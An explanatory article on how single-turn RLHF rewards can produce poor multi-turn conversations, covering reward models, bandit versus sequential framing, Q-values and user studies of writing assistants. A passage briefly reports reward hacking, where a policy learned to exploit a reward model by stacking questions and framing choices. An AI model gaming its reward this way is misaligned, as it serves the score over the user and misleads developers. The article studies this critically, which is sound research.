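# Why single-turn RLHF rewards can produce poor multi-turn conversations

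## How are chat models trained from ratings of single replies?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method took its standard form in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT and became widely known with ChatGPT.

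RLHF usually scores each reply on its own. But people mostly use chat models in conversations, and they care about the outcome, such as whether the letter got written or the bug got fixed. A model can score well on every reply and still leave its user worse off than a model that used one reply to ask what the user wanted. Research on multi-turn RLHF studies this gap between what training scores and what users want. Here, a turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a reply is everything the model writes in that turn.

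### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model trained only to predict internet text does not answer questions reliably. *RLHF Book Full Text*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before fine-tuning, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated web text. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that this stage used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, with contractors writing the example answers.

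For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine candidate replies. Each ranking yields one comparison for every pair of replies, so ranking nine replies yields 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the signal is noisy. They were told to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. Skipping those prompts probably removed some cases in which a good assistant would have asked a question first.

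To turn these choices into numbers, developers train a reward model: a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single score. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = sigmoid( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Here x is the text to be answered, y and y′ are two replies to it, r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. This loss is 0.31 if the model scored that reply one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower.

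The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both would not change the result. A score of 4.2 therefore means little on its own. Because people only compare replies to the same x, the fitting doesn't guarantee that scores at turn two and turn five are on the same scale, which makes adding up a model's scores over a conversation less reliable than it looks.

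The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The chat model now plays the part of a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply in any given conversation. The policy writes replies to a stock of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. What the algorithm tries to maximise, on average, is

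r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from that starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made some reply twenty times likelier than it was. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points, and the reply has to be worth at least that much extra score. Averaged over the policy's replies, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance between two probability distributions, which is why papers call this a KL penalty.

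Training includes a drift penalty because the reward model only approximates what users want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) describes how, when training optimizes the reward too strongly, the score keeps rising while actual usefulness rises for a time and then falls. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and Bilal, 2026) attributes part of this problem to reducing quality to a single number, because training can then focus narrowly on whichever aspect of quality most affects that number. A drift penalty limits this effect but doesn't change what the score measures.

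Many developers now use DPO, a method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning.

### Earlier turns are context

In "single-turn RLHF", "single" refers to the one reply that the policy generates and the reward model scores. The x in the formulas can be a transcript of any length that fits in the model's input, so the model can also see earlier messages.

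Take an invented conversation. A user asks for a three-day plan for Lisbon. In the second message she adds that she is bringing a toddler, in the third she drops the museums, in the fourth she wants restaurants, and in the fifth she asks for the whole plan on one page. Call her messages x₁ to x₅ and the replies y₁ to y₅. To make a training item, the developers keep the transcript up to x₅, obtain two versions of the fifth reply, and ask an annotator which is better. The item then looks like this:

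- context: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, x₄, y₄, x₅
- chosen reply: y₅
- rejected reply: y₅′

The model receives the user's five messages and its own four earlier replies as context, and training changes only the probability of the fifth reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes this conversion as the common way to apply single-turn methods to multi-turn data, and cites DPO's treatment of Anthropic's dialogue dataset as an example. In the Lisbon case, the first reply produced a plan without asking who was travelling, but training neither rewards nor penalizes it for the two rounds of repair that followed.

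*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from NVIDIA that follows this pattern. It holds 40,476 items with an average of 3.5 turns of context, and annotators judged only the last reply in each. Three to five people rated every pair of replies on a scale from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". The team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and discarded the pair if even those lay far apart. The prompts came from logs of real use, but the team did not want ChatGPT's replies in the data, even as context, so it had other models rewrite the intermediate replies. The users' follow-up messages therefore respond to replies that the annotators never saw, and training on such histories has its own effects.

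Other datasets have a label at every turn. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic study behind the dataset just mentioned, crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each of the model's turns, and chose one to continue with. Lambert notes that developers can unroll such a conversation into many training prompts. The Lisbon conversation would give five items, the first with x₁ as its context, the second with x₁, y₁ and x₂, and so on. Five items carry more information than one, but each still rewards a reply for being preferred to the alternative before anyone knows what the user will write next.

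### One choice or a chain of them

Reinforcement learning theory has a name for a problem with one choice and one score: a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context x, picks an action y, receives r(x, y), and the episode is over. The InstructGPT paper uses this very term. Its training environment presents a random customer prompt, takes a reply, returns the reward model's score and stops. The next prompt comes out of the dataset whatever the policy has just written. In symbols, the policy maximises

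the average of r(x, y), with x drawn from a fixed collection and y drawn from π

A Markov decision process, by contrast, has consequences built in. At turn h the conversation is in a state sₕ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₕ), the whole transcript so far. The policy picks a reply yₕ. The user then writes the next message, and its probabilities depend on sₕ and on yₕ. After some number of turns H the conversation ends, and the policy maximises

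the average of R(x₁, y₁, …, x_H, y_H), with every message after x₁ depending on the replies before it

R is a conversation-level reward, which scores a finished conversation by whether it served the user's goal and how efficiently. The r of ordinary RLHF is a single-turn reward, which scores one reply given the conversation so far, with no credit or blame for what happens later. Gao and colleagues point out that the decision process reduces to the bandit when H is 1, as do Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. For the final judgement, Gao and colleagues use an existing reward model's score for each finished conversation, while Lang and colleagues use a preference between two finished conversations that began with the same prompt.

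A decision process can represent how x₂ depends on the model's first reply, which a bandit cannot do. In the Lisbon conversation, the user's second message is an answer if the model opens by asking who is travelling, but a correction if it opens with a plan.

Some papers describe even ordinary RLHF as a sequential problem, which can cause confusion. They do so because a model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and standard algorithms treat those choices as a sequence. That sequence ends with the reply, and each new state in it is the old text plus the token the model has just picked. Both multi-turn papers also have to deal with the user's next message, which is uncertain and outside the model's control.

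A rollout is a continuation of a conversation from a given point, sampled from the policy and a real or simulated user. Rollouts give a way to value a reply by what comes of it. The Q-value of a reply is the final reward to expect if the model gives that reply now and then carries on with its current policy:

Q(s, y) = the average of R over rollouts that begin with reply y in state s

Suppose four rollouts that start with the reply "who is travelling?" end with rewards of 7, 9, 8 and 8, and four that start with an immediate plan end with 6, 8, 5 and 5. The averages, 8 for the question and 6 for the plan, are the estimated Q-values. An annotator who saw only the two opening replies might well have preferred the plan. Such estimates are unusually easy to obtain for language models, because developers can feed in the same half-finished transcript as often as they like and sample a new continuation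 each time, whereas a robot can't return to an earlier moment so easily.

Human users will not repeat the same conversation eight times, so researchers often rely on a user simulator, a language model prompted or trained to play the user. Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-it, a much larger model than the 8-billion-parameter one they were training. They report their results as win rates, where a win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to another's. Their judge was GPT-4. For InstructGPT, the judges were paid labelers, who preferred its largest version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. A win rate depends on the system used for comparison and on whether the judge reads one reply or the whole exchange.

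*Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), separates static tests, in which the model writes the next reply to a fixed transcript, from interactive tests, in which the next input depends on what the model wrote. A static test can therefore contain many turns and still, like the bandit setup, fail to measure how a reply affects later turns.

### What is public about current models

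The companies that sell the best-known chat models do not publish which rewards they use, in what proportions, or what unit of text each reward scores, so a statement that some commercial model "was trained on single replies" is at least partly a guess. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models.

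*RLHF Book Full Text* describes post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text, as a mixture of fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning (RLHF and its relatives) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, the answer to a maths problem. Umer and colleagues describe a field split into two largely disconnected tracks, with verifiable rewards used for maths and code, and preference methods used for open-ended writing that no program can check. Most advice, drafting and ordinary conversation falls on the preference side. Companies also gather preferences from live use, by showing a user two answers or a thumbs-up button. These signals also apply to a particular reply, though Lambert cautions that whether they feed into training varies by application.

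Several technical reports from 2026 describe training on reply-level preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, has an RLHF stage similar to InstructGPT's. The current policy writes replies to prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and an off-the-shelf reward model scores them, minus a penalty for length. This stage does not use the dataset's human labels. *TurnWise* (2026) experiments with Olmo 3 7B, a model with open training data, by adding synthetic multi-turn conversations to the model's existing preference mixture. No annotator compares the added replies. A reply from GPT-4.1 is treated as chosen and a reply from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as rejected.

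*Thomson* (2026) partly accounts for later consequences when selecting training data. It trains a research assistant that plans an investigation, retrieves evidence and writes a report, using completed runs cut into "pivotal decision points". A step qualifies if its output determines the next state of the research or contributes directly to the quality of the final report. Each training item is still, like the Lisbon one, a fixed prefix with a chosen and a rejected continuation.

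## How can every reply score well while the conversation goes badly?

Single-turn training raises r(x, y), but users care about the conversation-level reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, write this reward as R*(conversation | goal) because it depends on a goal that the user may never have stated explicitly. They point out that neither a high score at every turn nor a high total across turns guarantees a high R*. For example, an article can be incoherent even if the model wrote each section well. The gap also appears in much smaller tasks, and a two-turn example can quantify it.

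### Drafting or asking

A user asks a model to write a message to her landlord about a broken boiler, but doesn't say whether it should be friendly or firm. The model can guess the tone and write a draft straight away, or it can ask her which she wants.

Suppose an annotator scores each reply from 0 to 1, having seen only the conversation up to that point. A competent draft gets 0.8 in either tone, because the annotator doesn't know which one the user wants. A clarifying question asked before drafting gets 0.4, because it contains no message. If the assistant drafts first, the user asks for changes at the next turn, and a revision that makes them gets 0.8. If it asks first, the user answers, and a draft in the tone she chose gets 0.9.

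If the model guessed right, the final message has a quality of 0.9. If it guessed wrong, the revision fixes the sentences she complained about, but the message still sounds off and its quality is 0.5. Asking first also leads to a message with a quality of 0.9, but we subtract 0.1 for the extra turn she needed before she had anything to read.

| Conversation | Score, turn 1 | Score, turn 2 | Sum of scores | Final quality |
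|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, right guess | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Draft, wrong guess | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then draft | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

If the two tones are equally likely, drafting at once gives an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and asking gives 0.8, so the model should ask. But a greedy policy, one that picks whichever reply scores highest now, will draft, because the draft scores 0.8 and the question scores 0.4. Adding up the scores also favors drafting, by 1.6 to 1.3.

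Asking is not always better, though. Let p be the chance that the model guesses the right tone. Then

- quality expected from drafting: 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p
- quality expected from asking: 0.8

and asking wins only if 0.5 + 0.4p < 0.8, which means p < 0.75. If the user has been calling her landlord by his first name, and the model can be 80% confident that she wants the friendly version, drafting gives 0.82 and the question wastes her time.

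The same calculation works for other numbers. Write G for the final quality after a right guess, B for the quality after a wrong one, and c for the cost of asking. If asking leads to the same quality as a right guess, apart from its cost, the model should ask when

(1 − p) × (G − B) > c

The left side is the expected damage from guessing. For an impatient user with c = 0.2, the break-even falls to even odds, p = 0.5. If a wrong tone is easy to repair, so that B is 0.8, asking never does better than guessing at c = 0.1, however unsure the model is. A model that always asked would therefore sometimes ask when it should guess, and a reward that simply added a bonus for questions would train it to do so.

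### A short horizon and a wrong total

Two separate faults produce the wrong choice here. One is myopia, meaning that greedy training chooses each reply for its immediate score and ignores its effect on later turns. Myopia alone would cause the wrong choice if the revision at turn two scored only 0.4. The totals would then be 1.2 for drafting and 1.3 for asking, so the right reply would have the higher total, but a greedy policy would still draft because it ignores the score at turn two. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller who names too high a price, which may look bad at that turn but still be good as part of a plan to raise the final price.

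The other fault is that conversation quality is not a sum of reply scores. With the original numbers, the right guess and the wrong guess both total 1.6, but one ends at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. Looking further ahead cannot separate two conversations with the same total. Changing how much later turns count doesn't help either. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the next turn's score by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and greedy choice is equivalent to setting γ to 0. In the table, asking would win only if 0.4 + 0.9γ exceeded 0.8 + 0.8γ, which requires γ to be greater than 4.

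Summing the reply scores also rewards length. Ten mediocre replies at 0.6 total 6, while two replies at 0.9 that finish the job total 1.8. Averaging the scores removes that incentive but doesn't penalize extra turns.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests the averaged version. The policy held conversations with a simulated user, a reward model scored each reply given the conversation up to that point, and the reward for the whole rollout was the mean of these scores. The policy still learned to exploit the reward model. Some of its tricks had also appeared in single-turn training, such as stacking several questions in one reply and framing questions as a choice between options. The reward model's errors about single replies had carried over into the average. So training can run over many turns and still lack a conversation-level goal.

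The opposite case, a correct total with a short horizon, appears in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*. They did not train a chat model. They built a router, a program that decides at each turn which of several language models should answer. Each simulated user had a checklist of things the conversation was supposed to achieve, and a scorer gave one point for each item fulfilled and half a point for partial fulfilment. The reward for a turn was the change in the checklist score, R_t − R_{t−1}. These changes add up exactly to the final score:

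(R₁ − 0) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R_T − R_{T−1}) = R_T

Because the total is correct by construction, any remaining loss from greedy choice comes from considering only the current turn. Zhang and colleagues compared a greedy router, which took the largest gain available at the current turn, with one that searched ahead through simulated continuations. Both used the same scorer and simulated user. The conversations drew on chatbot logs, customer service and medical consultations, but the closed-source models were tested only on the chatbot logs. Success was measured as the average share of the checklist completed.

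| Models available to the router | Best single model | Greedy router | Look-ahead router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 77.6% | 83.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama | 72.6% | 79.7% | 86.5% |
| Closed-source models | 85.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

Greedy choice delivered about half or more of the total gain over the best single model, and looking ahead added another four to seven points. Those extra points are probably somewhat overstated, because the scorer that guided the search also graded the result, and a router that tries more continuations is more likely to find one that this scorer happens to rate highly. Zhang and colleagues treat the look-ahead figures as an approximate upper bound.

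A fairer comparison is between the small routers that did no searching in use. One that learned from the look-ahead router's choices reached 83.3% on the Qwen models, while one that learned from greedy choices reached 79.8%. The gap of about 3.5 points was still measured with a simulated user.

### Scoring a reply by where it leads

Greedy choice fails in the boiler example because it maximises the annotator's scores. It would work with Q-values, which measure the final quality each reply leads to on average. At even odds on the tone, drafting has a Q-value of 0.7 and asking has 0.8, so a greedy policy asks. When the model is 80% sure of the tone, the values are 0.82 and 0.8, so it drafts. Turn two is the last, so the Q-value there is just the final quality.

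Wu and colleagues train on Q-values of this kind, with R* as the final reward, and call them Multiturn-aware Rewards. Their R* has three parts: a score for success at the task, a language model judge's rating of engagement from 0 to 1, and a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. They cap the penalty at 1 so that it can't outweigh the other two parts too heavily.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a conversation reward even closer to the boiler example: how well the final answer covers what was needed, minus a fixed penalty λ for every turn. This reward arrives only at the end, so it cannot distinguish a good question in the middle from a bad one. The method therefore gives each question its own reward, which is a look-ahead value estimating what follows from the question, plus a capped bonus for the information it draws out immediately. A question that draws out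 nothing gets the average look-ahead value at that point in the conversation, minus λ. This is sensible because the question used a turn without giving the model any new information.

A Q-value depends on what the model would do next. Suppose the model asks the boiler user about tone and then ignores her answer. It picks the right tone half the time, so the expected quality is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and drafting now has the higher Q-value. The Q-values are correct for that model, since its questions waste her time. The question becomes worth asking only once the model has learned to use the answer, so developers have to keep re-estimating the values as the policy changes.

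### When the greedy choice is harmless

Some conversations pose no problem for single-turn scoring. A user might ask for the capital of Peru, then for 30 miles in kilometres, then for a synonym of "happy". She would ask the same three things whatever the model replied, and a bad answer to one doesn't make the next less useful. The value of the conversation is therefore the sum of the values of the three answers, and maximising each one separately maximises the total. Zhang and colleagues note that their router's problem splits into independent single-turn problems only if later user messages do not depend on the earlier dialogue. The value of each reply must also not depend on earlier replies, because otherwise the first reply could make the fourth less valuable even if the user's messages stayed the same.

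Greedy choice is also safe if the score already contains the future. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, use this idea to explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They call it an "unexplained decision" to treat a multi-turn dialogue as a bandit problem, with γ set to 0, and note that the method has nevertheless produced very capable models. Their suggestion is that people who compare two options may already be judging how far each one falls short of the best that could be done. In that case the number that training recovers is not a reward for the current step. It is the optimal advantage,

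A*(s, y) = Q*(s, y) − V*(s)

where Q* is the Q-value when the model plays perfectly from the next turn on, and V* is the value of the best reply available in state s. In the boiler example at even odds, V* is 0.8, so asking has an advantage of 0 and drafting has −0.1. Drafting trails asking by 0.1 in both Q* and A*, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the comparisons fit either one equally well.

Choosing the reply with the highest A* at each turn is optimal. In every state, the best reply has an advantage of exactly 0 and all others are negative. No later turn can score above 0, so a model gains nothing by accepting a lower score now in the hope of a higher one later. The discount factor doesn't matter either, because it multiplies a future whose best possible value is 0.

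Adding up such scores can be worse than using them greedily. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the learned score, so the best reply might score 0.3 or −0.3 instead of 0. This shift doesn't affect greedy choice, because it changes every reply's score by the same amount. But when a policy is trained to maximise the sum, each further step adds 0.3, which rewards never finishing, or subtracts 0.3, which rewards stopping as soon as possible.

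Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, artificial tasks where an agent moves between squares. Summing and greedy use led to different performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the better method was the one they had predicted from the bias towards stopping or carrying on. Chat training is not exactly like a grid world, but the arbitrary zero point comes from the same formula, so a developer who sums reward-model scores over a conversation could introduce the same bias.

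The argument works only if preference labels reflect what happens after the behaviour being judged. Evidence from grid worlds suggests they can. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) collected people's choices between short stretches of movement and found that regret, the amount by which a stretch falls short of the best possible play, predicted those choices better than the reward collected along the way. People can see that a stretch heading towards the goal is better than one heading away from it, even when both earn the same reward. But a grid world follows fixed rules. An annotator comparing a reply that offers a draft with one that asks a question has to guess what a stranger will write next, which is much harder to capture in a label.

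### An early experiment with talking programs

Researchers found years before ChatGPT that good replies can still make a bad conversation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe et al., 2016) studied small neural networks trained on film subtitles. These networks tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know", and when two copies talked to each other they got stuck. In one exchange, both sides repeated "See you later", which is fine as a single reply, until the conversation ended.

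The baseline was a model trained to maximise mutual information, which favours replies that are closely tied to the message they answer over replies that would fit anywhere. The new model started from that baseline. Two copies of it then held simulated conversations, first of two turns and eventually of five, and training maximised the total reward over the conversation. The team designed the reward by hand as a weighted sum of three parts:

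- ease of answering (weight 0.25), which was high if the reply was unlikely to draw one of eight dull responses
- information flow (0.25), which penalised a speaker for resembling its own previous turn
- coherence (0.5), which measured how well the reply and the preceding turns predicted each other

Paid judges then compared the two models in three ways, with three judges for every item.

| What the judges compared | Items | New model better | Baseline better | Tie |
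|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to respond to | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Judges saw almost no difference between the models' single replies but a large difference between their conversations. Excluding ties, the new model won 53% of the single-reply comparisons and 86% of the conversation comparisons. A small advantage per reply, added up over five turns, would explain little of that gap. If judges of conversations had only counted which model gave the better reply more often, and the turns were independent, the new model would have won about 55%. The judges must have been responding to something that a single reply doesn't show, most likely whether the conversation was progressing. For example, when asked "How old are you?", the new model replied "I'm 16, why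 are you asking?", while the baseline replied only "I'm 16."

The 2016 comparison cannot isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the two models differed in their reward as well as in their horizon. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) compared another model with a mutual-information baseline, and judges preferred the 2017 model by 62% to 18% on single replies and by 72% to 10% on conversations. Jiwei Li's Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that this model's reward scored one reply at a time, using a second network's estimate of the probability that a human had written the reply, given the preceding dialogue. A better reply-level reward produced about the same margin on conversations as the 2016 model achieved with simulated look-ahead.

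For three other reasons, the 2016 figures don't measure how today's chat models behave. The judges who rated single replies saw only one message and one answer, whereas annotators now usually see the earlier conversation and would notice a repeated "See you later". The conversations involved no human and no task, so judges could reward liveliness but not usefulness. The baseline model was also weak enough to fall into loops, which current models seldom do in ordinary use.

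The new model also fell into loops, which show the problem with summing reply scores. The reward penalised a turn only for resembling the same speaker's previous turn. In one simulated conversation, the two copies asked each other's name and age, answered "Daniel" and "Twelve", and then repeated the exchange. Each turn differed from the speaker's previous one, so the penalty never applied. Li and colleagues attributed the loop to the short conversation history available to the model, and they acknowledged that no hand-made reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good.

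Current language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, show a related pattern. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from multi-turn training mainly to completing long tasks and recovering from errors. The trained agents' individual steps were not consistently better than the untrained model's, and their overall advantage could shrink or even reverse when they had fewer turns to finish.

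## Why do helpful replies not always add up to a coherent document?

Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to write an engaging article. She asks the model for an introduction and later for a conclusion, and gets a good one each time. But the model wrote each reply to satisfy the latest request, so the two parts may not fit together, and the article may not do what she wanted. Wu and colleagues suggest that the better reply to the second request would have been to ask whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's engaging tone.

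A model that can read the introduction could often match its tone without asking. Good parts can still make a bad whole, for example when the rater judging one part can't see the others.

### Three sections and two tones

Suppose the article has an introduction, a body and a conclusion, and each can be formal or chatty. A rater who reads one section alone gives it 0.8 in either tone, so the score gives the model no reason to prefer one. If the model picks a tone at random for each section, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely articles. Only the all-formal and all-chatty articles have a consistent tone, so the chance of a consistent article is 25%. All eight have the same total score of 2.4, just as the right and wrong guesses had equal totals in the boiler example.

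With k tones and n sections, the chance of agreement is 1/kⁿ⁻¹. For two tones and five sections it is 1/16, or about 6%.

Real models are less random than this, because they tend to favor one tone. A model that writes formally 90% of the time produces three sections in the same tone with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. But if the user is equally likely to want either tone, this model writes all three sections in her preferred tone only 36.5% of the time. Even a model that never varies its tone matches her preference only half the time, whereas a model that asked her one question would know which tone to use.

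Ordinary single-turn RLHF should prevent most clashes of tone between sections, because each training item includes the transcript and raters therefore see the earlier sections. A rater who has just read a chatty introduction will mark down a formal conclusion, perhaps from 0.8 to 0.5, and a model trained on such ratings will learn to match the earlier tone. The first section can still have either tone, but the other two follow it, so the chance that all three agree rises from 25% to 100%, though the shared tone may still be wrong for the user.

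### Early choices that limit later sections

Seeing the transcript helps the model stay consistent with what it has already written, but it helps much less with an early choice of scope, structure or voice that makes later sections hard to write. For example, a first-person narrator can make the opening of a mystery more vivid, but then the narrator has to be present for every clue.

Suppose a user wants a 600-word article on why her town floods, and a rater compares two possible introductions. One commits the article to explaining six causes, and the other to explaining just one, a blocked culvert. The rater slightly prefers the first because it sounds more ambitious, but the remaining space is too short to explain six causes.

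| Introduction | Its score | Best possible body | Best possible conclusion | Quality of the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six causes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| One cause | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A greedy policy picks the introduction with the six causes, although its total reward is 2.0 and the other introduction's is 2.4. This failure is myopia, because the totals rank the two introductions correctly but the policy maximizes only the immediate reward. In the earlier example of clashing tones, the total itself was wrong.

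The later comparisons don't correct the mistake. At the second turn, the rater compares two bodies that are both cramped because they follow the six-cause introduction. Suppose one deserves 0.5 and the other 0.4, and the introduction lowered both scores by 0.3. Training uses only the 0.1 difference between them, so the 0.3 cancels out. The model learns to write the best cramped body it can, but not that it should have written a different introduction.

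The user can go back and ask for a new introduction. The article may then turn out fine, but she will have spent more time on it, so a study of this problem has to measure her time as well as the document's quality.

### The CollabLLM user study

Wu and colleagues measured both. They recruited 201 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. The workers first made rough notes on their topic, then spent at least eight turns with one of three anonymous assistants. The first was Llama-3.1-8B, the base model. The second was the same model with a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions and keep the user's long-term goal in mind. The third was CollabLLM, which they had trained on the simulated outcomes of conversations. The workers rated the interaction every three turns, then rated the document and the whole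 interaction at the end, all on a scale from 1 to 10.

Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time by 10.4% compared with the base model. It cut time by 15.6% compared with the prompted model. Sessions averaged about 28 minutes, so the saving over the base model was roughly three minutes. The eight-turn minimum may have reduced this saving, because an assistant that finished in five turns still had to continue.

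Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of those who used the base model. The difference is exactly 17.6 percentage points, so the headline satisfaction figure probably refers to this difference rather than to a 17.6% higher average rating. The shares who rated their document at least "good" were almost equal, at 91.4% and 88.5%. The reported percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, and with groups that small, the 95% confidence interval for the 17.6-point difference runs from about 0 to 35 points.

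Ratings of the base model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the other two rose. Early replies that caused problems later could explain the fall, but so could a small model losing track of a long conversation.

The participants' comments give some idea of what went wrong with each assistant:

- One user of the base model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything" and that there was no discussion. Another disliked that it kept coming up with different options.
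- The prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over".
- CollabLLM asked a user to repeat information he or she had already given, and didn't know enough about a recent sporting event.

Prompting the model to ask questions worked, but it wasn't enough to make the questions good. CollabLLM didn't fully solve that problem either.

The study is weaker evidence about coherence than the article example might suggest. The documents were supposed to be only 200 to 500 words long, and the instructions told participants not to hold the merging of text against the assistant. This was fair, since merging wasn't the assistant's job, but the flaw in the article example would show up where separately written pieces are joined. Wu and colleagues report that the base model produced coherent content, though it sometimes struggled to maintain context in long texts.

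We also can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from the reward. Unlike the two comparison models, CollabLLM had extra training on multi-turn conversations. In the offline data, GPT-4o, a much stronger model, played the assistant. Isolating the reward would require another group of users, working with the same model trained on the same kind of conversations but with each reply scored on its own. Wu and colleagues made comparisons of this sort in simulation, but not with people.

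### Does skipping the plan hurt the document?

A newer experiment keeps the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fixed and changes how it works with the writer. In *CoWriter*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) had 14 graduate students each write two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words, with ten research papers as sources for each post. The students wrote one post in a standard setup, with a chat window next to an editable document, and the other with the CoWriter tool, which leads the writer through setting a goal, brainstorming and outlining before any drafting.

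Much like the assistant in the article example, the standard assistant consistently did only drafting and local revision. With CoWriter, the share of sessions that included goal-setting was 86 percentage points higher, and the share that included outlining was 57 points higher. A language model did the labelling and agreed only moderately with human annotators, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

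Five human raters compared the finished posts on linguistic fluency, interestingness, logical fluency and coherence. Most preferred CoWriter's posts on the first two. On logical fluency and coherence, Amar and colleagues report only that CoWriter's posts did at least about as well as those from the standard setup. Writers using the standard setup with a 2026 model mostly skipped the plan, yet their posts seem to have been roughly as coherent. This suggests that planning didn't matter a great deal for coherence here, though the comparison covered only 14 pairs. One likely reason is that the model could read and edit the whole document at every turn, so writers didn't have to join separate fragments.

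CoWriter did help writers get the document they wanted. Eleven of the 14 writers said they would rather publish the CoWriter post under their own name, and one chose the other post. The CoWriter sessions were also slightly shorter (62 minutes against 68), even though they had more turns. CoWriter included other aids, such as a separate reviewer and more precise citations, so planning may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that for short documents and strong models, the larger problem is that the article, though coherent, isn't quite what the writer wanted.

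Part of the explanation may be that models tend to follow the writer's lead. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, analysed 87 short stories that a person and a model wrote in turns, over ten exchanges. The people introduced more new material, and the models mostly elaborated on it. However, both partners were told to continue from where the other had left off, which encourages elaboration. The measurements also cover only single turns, so they don't show whether the finished stories were good.

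### Accepted suggestions still need repair

Many writing tools offer short continuations that the writer can accept or reject. The acceptance rate is a natural score for the suggestions, and it usefully comes from the user, who knows what she wants to write. In *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) recorded 1,445 sessions in which 63 writers worked with GPT-3 this way. They measured time, length, acceptance rate and the share of the text the human wrote, among other outcomes, but not the coherence of the result.

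People sometimes accept suggestions that don't fit the document. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), most participants said they accepted suggestions mainly because they broadly agreed with the content. Many treated the text as a template they could change later, which seemed to make them more willing to accept it.

In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had thirty people use several versions of a writing assistant built on GPT-5.1, and measured both acceptance and the work that followed.

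| Basis for the suggestions | Accepted | Editing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby text only | 18.6% | 32.9 minutes |
| Also the writer's earlier choices | 21.6% | 31.1 minutes |
| Also a strategy for when and how to suggest | 27.9% | 31.3 minutes |

Acceptance rose by half from the first version to the last, but editing time fell by only about 5%. In a separate test on 60 existing articles, GPT-5.1 had the highest estimated acceptance rate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's suggestions needed the least repair, so choosing a model by acceptance alone would have left writers with more to fix.

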